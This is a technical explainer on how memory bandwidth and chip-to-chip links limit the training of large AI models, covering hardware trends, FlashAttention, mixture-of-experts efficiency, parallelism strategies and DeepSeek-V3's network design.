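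Memory-bound work speeds up only as fast as bandwidth grows. Estimates of bandwidth growth range from 18% to 33% a year. Estimates of compute growth vary more, from 35% to 69% a year even excluding Gholami and colleagues.

### Links between chips

Bandwidth between chips has grown even more slowly than memory bandwidth in the two estimates that cover both. McCalpin estimates that interconnect bandwidth grew about 20% a year, while Gholami and colleagues report a 1.4-fold increase every two years, or 18% a year. The ratio of compute to interconnect bandwidth therefore grew by 25–33% a year on McCalpin's figures and 46% a year on those of Gholami and colleagues.

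McCalpin gives two reasons. The data rate per pin rises by only about 20% a year. Designers are also reluctant to make links wider, because the switches that connect many computers have a limited number of pins, and wider links leave a switch with fewer ports.

Epoch AI did not fit a trend for interconnect bandwidth. Doing so is difficult because, as with tensor cores, the growth rate depends on whether one counts a switch to a new technology. In Epoch AI's data, PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and devices such as GPUs, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, or 12% a year. NVIDIA also developed NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs, which gives the H100 900 GB/s. Going from PCI Express in 2011 to NVLink in 2022 is an increase of 35% a year.

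NVLink bandwidth has also grown at about 35% a year since then, to 3 TB/s on Rubin, according to NVIDIA. Wccftech published an earlier specification of 3.6 TB/s, which would have made the growth rate 41%. NVLink connects GPUs within a server or rack, so this rate does not apply to the slower network between racks.

### Do the latest chips follow the trend?

A simple test is to start from the H100 in 2022 and apply the growth rates for NVIDIA's best GPUs for four years.

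| | H100 (2022) | Extrapolated to 2026 | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute | 989 TFLOP/s | 8,010 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 9.5 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Machine balance | 295 FLOP per byte | 848 FLOP per byte | 208 FLOP per byte |

Rubin has half the compute and twice the bandwidth that the trend implies, so the extrapolated machine balance is four times too high. The test favors the extrapolation, because the growth rates come from data up to 2025, which nobody had in 2022. Epoch AI's slower rate of 14% a year would also have given the wrong balance, about 500.

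With 8-bit numbers, the trend in compute continued. Peak speed rose 72% a year, from 1,979 to 17,500 TFLOP/s, and machine balance rose 11% a year, from 591 to 911 FLOP per byte. The gap is therefore still widening for developers who train with 8-bit numbers, though at about a third of the fitted 16-bit rate. For those who still use 16-bit numbers, it has narrowed by 8% a year since the H100.

These growth rates depend heavily on the starting chip. From the P100 (2016) to Rubin, 16-bit machine balance grew by an average of 22% a year, but from the V100 (2017) to Rubin it grew by only 5% a year. A fitted exponential spreads the one-year jump from tensor cores over the whole period and projects it into the future, when there may be no comparable jump.

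A straight-line extrapolation is therefore unreliable even one or two chip generations ahead. Manufacturers' announced specifications are a better guide over that period, although Rubin's changed several times. Compute will probably grow faster than bandwidth again over the next decade, but the fitted rates don't determine by how much.

The jump in Rubin's bandwidth may also be a one-time gain. Bandwidth per GPU grew by 55% a year from the H100 to Rubin because NVIDIA used more memory stacks, each with more and faster wires. Ma and Patterson list the maximum bandwidth of a single stack in each generation of HBM, which rose from 128 GB/s in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in 2026, or 24% a year. NVIDIA would have to keep adding stacks to beat that rate for long, and there is little room for more. If bandwidth per GPU slowed to 24% a year while 16-bit compute kept growing at the 42% a year it has averaged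 since the H100, machine balance would start rising again, by about 15% a year.

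## Does memory bandwidth limit training on one chip?

Memory bandwidth limits many of the smaller steps in training, but not the large matrix multiplications that contain nearly all of the FLOP, as long as each multiplication covers enough tokens. In a 2020 profile, those bandwidth-limited steps took more than a third of the time, and programmers have since reduced that time by keeping more of the data on the chip.

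### How large the matrices have to be

To multiply two n × n matrices, a chip does n multiply-adds for each of the n² results, or 2n³ FLOP in total. With 16-bit numbers, it has to read two matrices and write one, which moves at least 6n² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

**2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 FLOP per byte**

The H100's machine balance is 295 FLOP per byte, so it needs matrices about 890 numbers wide to reach its peak. For matrices 300 numbers wide, the intensity is only 100 FLOP per byte, so by the roofline rule the chip reaches at most a third of its peak.

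*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives almost the same width, 896, for 8-bit numbers, because shorter numbers speed up the H100's arithmetic and data transfers equally. The small difference comes from rounding the chip's peak up to 2,000 TFLOP/s.

Because intensity is n/3, the smallest efficient matrix grows in proportion to machine balance:

| GPU | Machine balance at 16 bits (FLOP per byte) | Smallest efficient width |
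|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 29 | 90 |
| V100 (2017) | 139 | 420 |
| A100 (2020) | 153 | 460 |
| H100 (2022) | 295 | 890 |
| B200 (2024) | 281 | 840 |
| Rubin (2026) | 208 | 620 |

The arithmetic in that smallest multiplication grows with the cube of the width, so it rose about a thousandfold from the P100 to the H100. Rubin has lowered the minimum width for 16-bit numbers, but for 8-bit numbers the minimum is about 1,370, compared with 890 on the H100.

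These widths are lower limits, because starting any operation takes time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100. At peak speed, the A100 would finish a multiplication of width 460 in 0.6 microseconds, so running just one would still leave the chip mostly idle.

Matrices in training are usually not square. If a chip multiplies T tokens by a weight matrix of K × N numbers, the intensity with 16-bit numbers is

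**1 ÷ (1/T + 1/K + 1/N) FLOP per byte**

The smallest of the three dimensions has the most influence on arithmetic intensity. K and N depend on the design of the model, so developers raise the intensity mainly by processing more tokens at once. With a weight matrix of 12,288 × 6,144, an H100 needs about 320 tokens per multiplication to reach its peak computing speed.

Real training runs can be well above this. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, used multiplications with a weight matrix of this size and 2,048 tokens. Each multiplication has an intensity of 1,365 FLOP per byte, nine times the A100's machine balance. On that chip, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond and the data movement takes about 0.1 milliseconds. The two multiplications in the backward pass have the same intensity because they use the same three dimensions in a different order.

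The backward pass has a stricter requirement when developers process a batch in pieces. For each piece, the chip has to read the running totals of the weight gradients (the numbers that show how to change each weight), add the new gradients and write the totals back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that to keep the arithmetic units busy, each piece must contain at least 278 tokens on V100s, 401 on A100s and 591 on H100s. Pretraining batches often contain millions of tokens, so developers can usually meet this requirement. It becomes harder to meet when thousands of chips share the batch, which the next two sections cover.

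### The steps that stay limited by bandwidth

Processing more tokens at once doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of steps that process each number separately, because the data grow as fast as the arithmetic. Activation functions, such as setting negative values to zero, do about one operation per number. Normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard range, does a handful. Both have an intensity of at most a few FLOP per byte.

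Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, is a less obvious case because it consists partly of matrix multiplications. For each token, the model calculates three vectors called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the values.

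For a sequence of N tokens, the scores form an N × N matrix, but each query and key has only d numbers, typically 64 or 128. With N = 1,024 and d = 64, as in the language model GPT-2, the formula above gives an intensity of 57 FLOP per byte. The intensity stays below d however long the sequence is. If the chip writes the scores to main memory, calculating them is therefore memory-bound on every GPU in the table except the P100. Softmax has an even lower intensity because it does only a few operations per score.

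The weight update also has a low intensity, but the time it takes doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule for updating weights), keeps two running averages for every weight. With 32-bit numbers, it reads four numbers and writes three for each weight, which moves 28 bytes. On an H100, this takes as long as the matrix arithmetic for one weight over about 1,400 tokens. That is 0.03% of Falcon-180B's batch of 4.2 million tokens, provided the weights are split among the chips so that each is updated only once.

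Some newer optimizers take more time. Muon runs a series of matrix multiplications, called Newton-Schulz, on the update for each weight matrix. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that this takes 2% of training time for the language model Kimi K2 and 17% in another idealized case. The 2% is optimistic because it assumes that most of the work overlaps with the backward pass. Since Newton-Schulz consists of matrix multiplications, arithmetic takes most of its time when the matrices are large.

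### How much time these steps take

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured one layer of BERT-large, a 2018 language model, during training on a V100. They used the software framework PyTorch and a batch of eight sequences of 512 tokens.

| Type of operation | Share of FLOP | Share of run time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation, including softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% |
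| Steps on separate numbers | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The operations in the last two rows account for 0.2% of the arithmetic but 39% of the time, so each FLOP in them takes about 300 times as long as one in a matrix multiplication. With the same memory bandwidth, doubling the speed of matrix multiplication would have made the layer only 1.44 times as fast, and even infinitely fast tensor cores would have made it only 2.6 times as fast.

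Memory bandwidth was a smaller problem in a more recent profile. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) profiled the training of Llama 3 8B with 16-bit numbers on eight of AMD's MI300X GPUs. Matrix multiplications outside attention took about 60% of the forward and backward passes. The 2020 figure was similar but included the multiplications inside attention. In *Chopper*, those ran as a separate, optimized program that took about as long as the largest of the other matrix multiplications, so normalisation and the steps on separate numbers must have taken clearly less than 39%. Normalisation took the largest part of that remainder. The weight update took a marginal share, and its duration didn't change with batch size, as the calculation above implies.

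Kurzynski and colleagues also analysed why matrix multiplications and attention ran below peak speed. The largest cause was that the chips ran below their maximum clock speed to stay within their power limit. A newer version of the software that divides the model among the GPUs raised the average clock speed by 20–25% at the same power. They suspect this was because it used memory more predictably. If so, memory use affected the speed of the arithmetic through power rather than bandwidth. This hypothesis is based on one model on one type of chip.

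Some training steps are still limited by memory bandwidth. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which covers further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend chips, describes a "memory-bound vector tail" of operations that spend most of their time moving data. Its main remedy is to fuse these operations.

### Fusing operations

Suppose a program adds a constant to every 16-bit number in a large matrix, sets the negative results to zero and then rescales the whole matrix. If it runs these steps as three separate operations, each one reads 2 bytes per number from main memory and writes 2 back, for a total of 12 bytes per number. A fused operation reads each number once, does all three steps while the number is in a register, and writes the result. It moves 4 bytes per number, so it takes about a third of the time.

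Two operations are easy to fuse if they go through the data in the same order. Ivanov and colleagues also allowed one of the operations to combine many numbers into one, as normalisation does when it calculates an average. They fused operations wherever these rules allowed and changed how the matrices were laid out in memory. Data movement fell by up to 23%, and the BERT layer ran 1.30 times as fast as in general-purpose frameworks. If the memory-bound time fell in proportion to the data, that alone would have made the layer only about 10% faster. Better layouts, which sped up some matrix multiplications by up to 52%, probably account for much of the rest.

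Training limits how much memory traffic fusion can save, because the backward pass often needs the intermediate results. If the program in the example has to store the output of all three steps, it moves 8 bytes per number instead of 4. It can avoid this by storing only the input and repeating the arithmetic, which takes little compute, during the backward pass.

The program can also attach such steps to a matrix multiplication and apply them before it writes the results to memory, so they need almost no data movement of their own. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave these steps out of their model of training partly for this reason, and partly because a layer's matrix arithmetic per token grows with the square of its width, while the work on separate numbers grows only in proportion to the width. Falcon-180B is 12 times as wide as BERT-large, so these steps are about a twelfth as large relative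 to its matrix multiplications, which makes BERT's 39% a poor guide to the largest models.

### FlashAttention

Ordinary fusion does not work well for attention, because softmax needs a whole row of scores before it can calculate any of that row's weights. Programs therefore used to write the N × N matrix of scores to main memory, read it back for softmax, write the weights, and read them back to average the values. In GPT-2, the score matrix has 16 times as many numbers as the queries.

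Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, showed how to get the same result without ever storing the full matrix in main memory:

1. The program cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into the fast memory inside a core, which holds 192 KB on an A100.
2. It loads one block of keys and values, and calculates their scores with one block of queries.
3. It applies softmax to these scores as if they were the whole row, and keeps each row's maximum and sum so far.
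4. It averages the values in the block, adds the result to the output and discards the scores.
5. It repeats this for the other blocks. When a block changes a row's maximum or sum, it rescales the earlier output to match.

The rescaling makes the result exact. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results across the row. Programs first subtract the row's maximum from each score to avoid huge numbers. For example, a row with the scores 1, 3, 5 and 2 can be split into two blocks. The first block has a maximum of 3 and a sum of e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135. The second raises the maximum to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by e³⁻⁵, which gives 0.154, and adds e⁰ + e⁻³ = 1.050. The total is 1.203, the same as when the program processes all four scores at once.

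In the backward pass, the program recalculates the scores block by block from the queries and keys, using the maxima and sums it saved.

Dao and colleagues report that, for GPT-2 medium on an A100, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved only 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB. It was almost six times as fast, taking 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7 for the forward and backward passes together. The gain for a whole training run depends on how much of the time goes to attention. With FlashAttention, BERT-large trained 15% faster than the existing speed record on sequences of 512 tokens, and GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common software of the time on sequences of 1,024.

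### Attention on current chips

Later versions adapted the method to new hardware. FlashAttention-2 also divided up the sequence to spread the work over more cores, and FlashAttention-3 overlapped data movement, matrix multiplication and softmax on the H100. The latest numbered version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues), reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on a B200 with 16-bit numbers, or 71% of the chip's peak. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

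At this speed, main memory is no longer the biggest obstacle. The B200's tensor cores do twice as much per clock cycle as the H100's, but the connection to each core's fast memory and the units that calculate exponentials for softmax have not sped up. The table shows how many cycles one core needs for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, with d = 128.

| Part of the core | H100, per cycle | B200, per cycle | Forward pass on B200 | Backward pass on B200 |
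|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 4,096 FLOP | 8,192 FLOP | 1,024 cycles | 2,560 cycles |
| Exponential units | 16 results | 16 results | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| Fast memory in the core | 128 bytes | 128 bytes | 768 cycles | 3,328 cycles |

On an H100, the tensor cores would need 2,048 cycles for the forward pass and would be the limit. On a B200, the exponentials take as long as the matrix multiplications in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the core's own memory is the slowest part, taking 30% longer than the tensor cores, so data movement again lags behind arithmetic, this time inside the chip.

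Zadouri and colleagues calculate 10–25% of the exponentials with ordinary multiply-adds because there are too few exponential units. They also rescale the results only when a row's maximum has risen enough to change them by a factor of more than 256. In the backward pass, pairs of thread blocks share some of the data, so each block loads less.

Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) go further in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, subtracting a fixed number instead of the running maximum, which removes most of the rescaling. Their version is on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 in tests on a B200 with up to 32,768 tokens. Most language models require causal attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier tokens. The gain is smaller in that case, with the backward pass 8.0% faster but the forward pass 1.5% slower.

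Using shorter numbers does little to speed up the exponentials. With 4-bit numbers, the B200's tensor cores would finish the forward block in about 256 cycles, but the exponential units would still need 1,024. *Attn-QAT* (2026) finds that this prevents attention from benefiting from the tensor cores' fourfold speed advantage, and that converting the softmax weights to 4 bits adds work to the slowest step. NVIDIA doubled the speed of the exponential units in the B300, the B200's successor. *Attn-QAT* predicts that on Rubin, attention would run about twice as fast with its mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, if the chip also calculates the exponentials in 16 bits.

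### Models with experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest weight matrices in a layer with many separate sets of matrices, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more weights without more arithmetic per token. But each expert receives only part of the batch, so the chip processes fewer tokens with each weight it loads.

Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *SonicMoE*, derive the intensity of one expert in the forward pass. If the model is d numbers wide, the expert's inner layer is n numbers wide and the expert receives Tₑ tokens, the intensity with 16-bit numbers is

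**3 ÷ (2/d + 2/n + 3/Tₑ) FLOP per byte**

Smaller experts lower n, and using a smaller share of the experts for each token lowers Tₑ. The next table applies the formula to 8,192 tokens and a model 4,096 numbers wide. All four designs do the same amount of arithmetic per token, and each splits the tokens evenly among its experts.

| Design | Inner width n | Weights, relative to one large network | Tokens per expert | Intensity (FLOP per byte) |
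|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large network | 16,384 | 1× | 8,192 | 3,072 |
| 2 of 8 experts | 8,192 | 4× | 2,048 | 1,365 |
| 8 of 32 experts | 2,048 | 4× | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 8 of 256 experts | 2,048 | 32× | 256 | 228 |

Only the last design falls below the H100's machine balance of 295, and it could still reach 77% of the chip's peak. A larger batch solves the problem, but the design with 256 experts needs about 11,000 tokens to become compute-bound on an H100, compared with about 310 for the single network.

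Developers have been moving toward such designs because they give better models for the same amount of arithmetic. Mixtral 8x22B used a quarter of its experts for each token, while the more recent Qwen3-Next-80B uses 10 of 512, or 2%. Guo and colleagues found that speed falls as the number of experts grows and the number used per token stays the same. Part of the slowdown comes from loading more weights, and the rest comes from padding. The software processes tokens in blocks, so with a block size of 128, an expert that receives 130 tokens needs as much arithmetic as one that receives 256.

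Better software can recover much of this. *SonicMoE* loads and stores data while the tensor cores are working, and avoids saving some intermediate results. With it, 64 H100s trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 213 billion tokens a day, compared with 225 billion on 96 H100s using an earlier program, ScatterMoE, so each chip processed 42% more tokens. Rounding the number of tokens per expert to whole blocks made the expert layers up to a further 16% faster in very sparse models, with similar model quality in tests. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers should aim for the best model per hour of computing time, since a design that needs fewer FLOP can also do fewer of them per second.

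## What does it cost to spread training over many chips?

Chips that share a training run have to send each other results, and any time they spend waiting for those results lowers utilization. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on increasing numbers of H100s. Each chip processed 37% less text per second in a cluster of 2,048 than in a cluster of 128, although splitting the work differently recovered much of the loss.

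Developers have to split the training of large models over many chips. One H100 running at peak speed would need more than 1,200 years to do the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that went into Llama 3.1 405B. The model wouldn't fit in its memory either. With 32-bit numbers, a weight, its gradient and Adam's two running averages together take up 16 bytes, so 405 billion weights need about 6.5 TB, which is as much memory as 81 H100s have.

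### Four ways to split the work

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All the weights, and a share of the batch | Gradients | Once per weight update |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every weight matrix | Partial results for every token | In every layer, forward and backward |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Finished results for every token | When a token reaches the next chip's layers |
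| Expert parallelism | Some of each layer's experts | The numbers that represent a token | Before and after the token's expert does its work |

According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, there are only four ways to spread the matrix multiplications that make up most of training over many chips. Developers can split a single multiplication along its tokens (data parallelism) or its weights (tensor parallelism), or they can assign different multiplications to different chips, either by layer or by expert.

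The timing of communication between chips matters as much as the amount. In data parallelism, a chip can send the gradients of one layer while it calculates those of another, but in tensor parallelism, the next layer can't start until the chips have combined their partial results.

Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, because every chip stores the same weights. In the sharded version, each chip permanently stores only a share of the weights, gradients and optimizer data, and collects the rest of a layer's weights from the other chips shortly before it needs them. Sharding is one of the most common ways to train language models, but a chip has to wait if the weights arrive late.

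### Adding up numbers across chips

Data and tensor parallelism both depend on an operation called all-reduce. Each of N chips has its own partial sum for the same number, and every chip needs the total. Suppose that each message carries one number, the sum its sender has accumulated so far. No chip can know the total until at least N − 1 messages have arrived somewhere, because the contributions of the other N − 1 chips all have to reach it. After that, the other N − 1 chips each have to receive at least one more message. That makes at least 2(N − 1) messages, so on average each chip receives

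**2(N − 1) ÷ N ≈ 2 numbers for every number in the sum**

Real programs can reach this minimum. Take four chips that each have a gradient for every weight:

1. Each chip takes charge of a quarter of the weights. It receives the other three chips' gradients for that quarter and adds them to its own.
2. Each chip then receives the finished sums for the other three quarters.

A chip receives three quarters of a full list in each of the two steps, for a total of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 lists. In sharded data parallelism, each chip updates its quarter of the weights between the two steps, then sends out the new weights instead of gradients. Network switches that do the additions can roughly halve the amount of data each chip has to receive.

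The amount of data per chip therefore hardly grows with the number of chips, but the delay can grow. NVIDIA's communication library passes data around a ring for the two separate steps, so the data makes more stops as chips are added. Fernandez and colleagues measured the speed of each operation on 4 to 512 servers. A complete all-reduce, for which the library can also use a tree-shaped route, scaled well, but collecting weights around a ring soon became limited by latency.

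### How much each method sends

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how many numbers all the chips together receive per weight update. In their formulas, the model has P parameters in L layers. It is d numbers wide, and each layer has an inner width of f. A batch contains b tokens, and the method splits the work into N parts.

The last column gives the value of each formula for 64 chips, a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 64 layers, d = 10,000 and f = 40,000. Each layer has two weight matrices, so P is 51 billion. The expert row is for a model in which every layer has experts of that size and each token goes to one of them.

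| Method | Numbers received by all chips | Received per chip, at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2P(N − 1) | 202 GB |
| Tensor | about 8bL√(dfN), for large N | 10,240 GB |
| Pipeline | 2bd(N − 1) | 158 GB |
| Expert | 2bd(L − 1)(N − 1) ÷ N | 155 GB |

Tensor parallelism sends about 50 times as much data as any other method here, because every layer has to combine results for all 4 million tokens. The data sent by data parallelism depends on the number of weights, not the number of tokens, so a larger batch reduces the data sent per token.

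Total traffic between chips grows in proportion to the number of parts for data and pipeline parallelism, but only with the square root of that number for tensor parallelism. If all links were equally fast, the way to minimize traffic on a cluster 16 times as large would be to double the data and pipeline splits and quadruple the tensor split (2 × 2 × 4 = 16). Splitting in several directions at once also leaves each chip with matrix multiplications whose three dimensions are closer to equal. The sum 1/T + 1/K + 1/N from the previous section determines traffic to a chip's own memory and largely determines traffic between chips, and both are lowest when the three dimensions are equal.

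### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism sends little data, but it makes chips wait for another reason. If the whole batch went through a pipeline of 16 chips in one piece, only one chip would be working at any time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. The last chip still has to wait while the first piece passes through the 15 others, and the first chip waits in the same way during the backward pass. With N stages, the share of time each chip is idle is

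**(N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)**

Each stage of a 16-stage pipeline is idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% with 64. More microbatches would reduce idle time further, but a chip has to read its weights and update its gradient totals for each one, so small microbatches are slowed by the memory limits described in the previous section.

Developers can reduce idle time in two other ways. The first is to give each chip several separate groups of layers, so that every microbatch passes through the chips several times. With four groups per chip, the idle share for 64 microbatches drops from 19% to about 6%. The data sent rises roughly fourfold, but this is usually worthwhile. In the second method, each chip first calculates how the error depends on the previous stage's results and sends this back, since that stage needs nothing else from it. The chip calculates the gradients of its own weights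 later, when it would otherwise be idle. With 16 stages and at least 31 microbatches, this can remove the idle time completely, but it takes about twice as much memory as the first method.

### Fast links and slow networks

An AI cluster has two kinds of interconnect. NVLink connects chips within a server or rack, and a slower network of cards and switches, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the servers or racks to each other. NVIDIA's NVLink figures add both directions together, so an H100 rated at 900 GB/s can receive 450 GB/s. The table gives the speed in one direction. NVIDIA made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink, to comply with export rules. The H100 row assumes the same network card as the H800.

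| System | GPUs in the fast group | NVLink per GPU | Network per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 200 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 4 |
| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 9 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | – | – |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | 225 GB/s | 6.7 |

An H100 can do 295 operations with 16-bit numbers in the time one byte arrives from its memory, about 2,200 in the time one arrives over NVLink, and about 20,000 in the time one arrives over the network. The corresponding figures for Rubin are 208, 2,700 and 18,000. The network has therefore kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic but not with 8-bit arithmetic, for which the number of operations per byte received over the network roughly doubled, from 40,000 to 78,000.

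Rubin's row uses NVIDIA's revised specifications, which lowered NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s in both directions combined. PCWPlus reports that the total network bandwidth for a rack also rose, from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. The ratio of NVLink to network bandwidth therefore fell from 9 to 6.7, mostly because NVLink became slower.

In the 64-chip example, each chip has about 19 seconds of arithmetic per update if it is an H100 running at its peak. This is how long the transfers would take:

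| Method | Over NVLink at 450 GB/s | Over the network at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.4 s | 4.0 s |
| Tensor | 23 s | 205 s |
| Pipeline | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Expert | 0.3 s | 3.1 s |

Tensor parallelism over the network is impractical here, so developers normally keep it within the group of chips joined by fast links. The other methods can use the network, provided most of the data transfer happens while the chips are computing.

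Data parallelism alone also leaves chips waiting most of the time once the cluster is large enough. If the developer keeps the batch at 4 million tokens and uses 2,048 H100s, each chip finishes its arithmetic in 0.6 seconds but takes 4.1 seconds to receive about 205 GB of gradients. The developer can avoid most of this wait by also using tensor parallelism, which splits every weight matrix over the eight chips in a server. Each chip then handles gradients for an eighth of the weights, which takes 0.5 seconds over the network, and tensor parallelism adds less than 0.2 seconds over NVLink.

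A larger fast group allows a wider tensor split and keeps more expert traffic off the network. NVIDIA went from 8 GPUs to 72 with the GB200 rack and kept that number for Rubin. The next step is uncertain because the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra has reportedly been delayed to 2028. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, cited in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026), blames problems with a large circuit board inside the rack. NVIDIA reportedly dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) identifies the delayed product as Kyber NVL144, a name that implies 144 GPUs, and gives its earlier date as 2027. NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay.

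### Measured losses

Fernandez and colleagues trained models built like Llama 2, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on servers with eight GPUs each. In the test with the 7-billion-parameter model, each GPU processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, regardless of the number of GPUs. Up to 128 GPUs, most of the transfers took place while the GPUs were computing. Beyond that, the transfers took longer than the computation they overlapped with. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs, a 16-fold increase, raised total speed only 10-fold. Power per GPU fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

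These runs used sharded data parallelism alone. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs made training 53% faster. If that figure refers to the same setup, each GPU then ran at about 96% of its speed in the 128-GPU cluster. The earlier advice not to split a model that fits into memory came from studies that did not use sharding. Small splits worked best, and waiting times rose sharply once a tensor or pipeline group extended over more than one server.

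The losses were worse when the total batch stayed the same. With 32 sequences per update and the best split for each cluster size, utilization fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to below 15% on 256. That batch has only 131,000 tokens, far fewer than the millions in a typical large run, so the drop came with far fewer GPUs than it would in practice. But utilization also fell at larger scale, by more than 30% between 512 and 2,048 GPUs.

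Newer chips made the problem worse. With the best split for each chip, utilization was 59.7% on A100s and 40.8% on H100s. Peak speed more than tripled from the A100 to the H100, while NVLink bandwidth grew by 50%. Multiplying utilization by peak speed gives 186 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 403 TFLOP/s for the H100, so the H100 trained 2.2 times as fast with 3.2 times the peak speed. This is the clearest measurement here of how much training speed is lost because data movement has improved less than arithmetic, although the loss reflects memory bandwidth as well as link bandwidth.

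The 2026 Beam run on B300s was lower still, at 21%, but one figure for a different model isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to the links.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and had to design the model around their slow NVLink (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

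DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training, because it was inefficient at the H800's NVLink speed. It relied on pipeline and expert parallelism, but expert parallelism required much more communication than in the example above. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The 256 experts are spread over eight servers, with four on each GPU. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, its numbers would have to be sent over the network eight times.

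The design reduces network traffic in two ways. When several of a token's experts are on the same server, the token crosses the network once and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. Each token's eight experts must also be on at most four servers. If they were chosen at random, they would be on 5.3 servers on average, so this limit cuts network traffic by about a quarter on average and by half in the worst case. The design relies on NVLink because, even on the H800, it is four times as fast as the network.

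DeepSeek also sends tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves that part of the traffic. The results come back in 16 bits because they need more accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tried a logarithmic number format that was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers, but did not adopt it because converting to and from it could add 50–100% to the transfer time.

Even after these savings, a rough calculation shows that the network was about as busy as the tensor cores. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take up 1 byte each on the way to the experts and 2 on the way back. Exchanging them with four servers in each of 61 layers moves about 5 MB. If the backward pass moves as much again, a token needs about 10 MB of network traffic, which takes 0.26 milliseconds at the 40 GB/s that a network card achieves in practice. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.25 milliseconds at the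 chip's 16-bit peak. Without overlap, the chips would have waited for the network up to half the time. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, therefore transfers data for some tokens while the chips do the calculations for others.

The overlap required up to 20 of each GPU's cores to forward data, add up results and convert number formats instead of training the model. Zhao and colleagues recommend that chipmakers build separate hardware for these tasks and connect it to both NVLink and the network.

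DeepSeek saved money by splitting its network into eight separate networks, each connecting one GPU from every server. This design can connect up to 16,384 GPUs with two layers of switches instead of three. By the paper's estimates, it costs about $4,400 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a standard three-layer network.

Much of this would be unnecessary if fast links connected more chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending each of 32 tokens to nine experts and returning the results takes 121 microseconds over a 400 Gbit/s network card, but 6.7 microseconds over the NVLink of a GB200 rack. These figures are for running the finished model and assume full link speed, which links rarely reach with such small messages.

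## How large can a training run get before data movement stops it?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month training run on H100s starts to lose utilization at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP is impossible with any number of chips. The largest run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. The first limit is about 21 times that size and the second about 21,000 times. Both limits depend heavily on assumptions about how developers train, and newer chips have probably raised the first considerably.

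### What has to happen in order

Adding chips speeds up a run only if the chips can work at the same time, and two parts of training have to happen in order. Each layer needs the results of the layer before it, and each weight update starts from the weights the previous update produced. The methods in the previous section divide the arithmetic within an update, but the updates must still happen in sequence.

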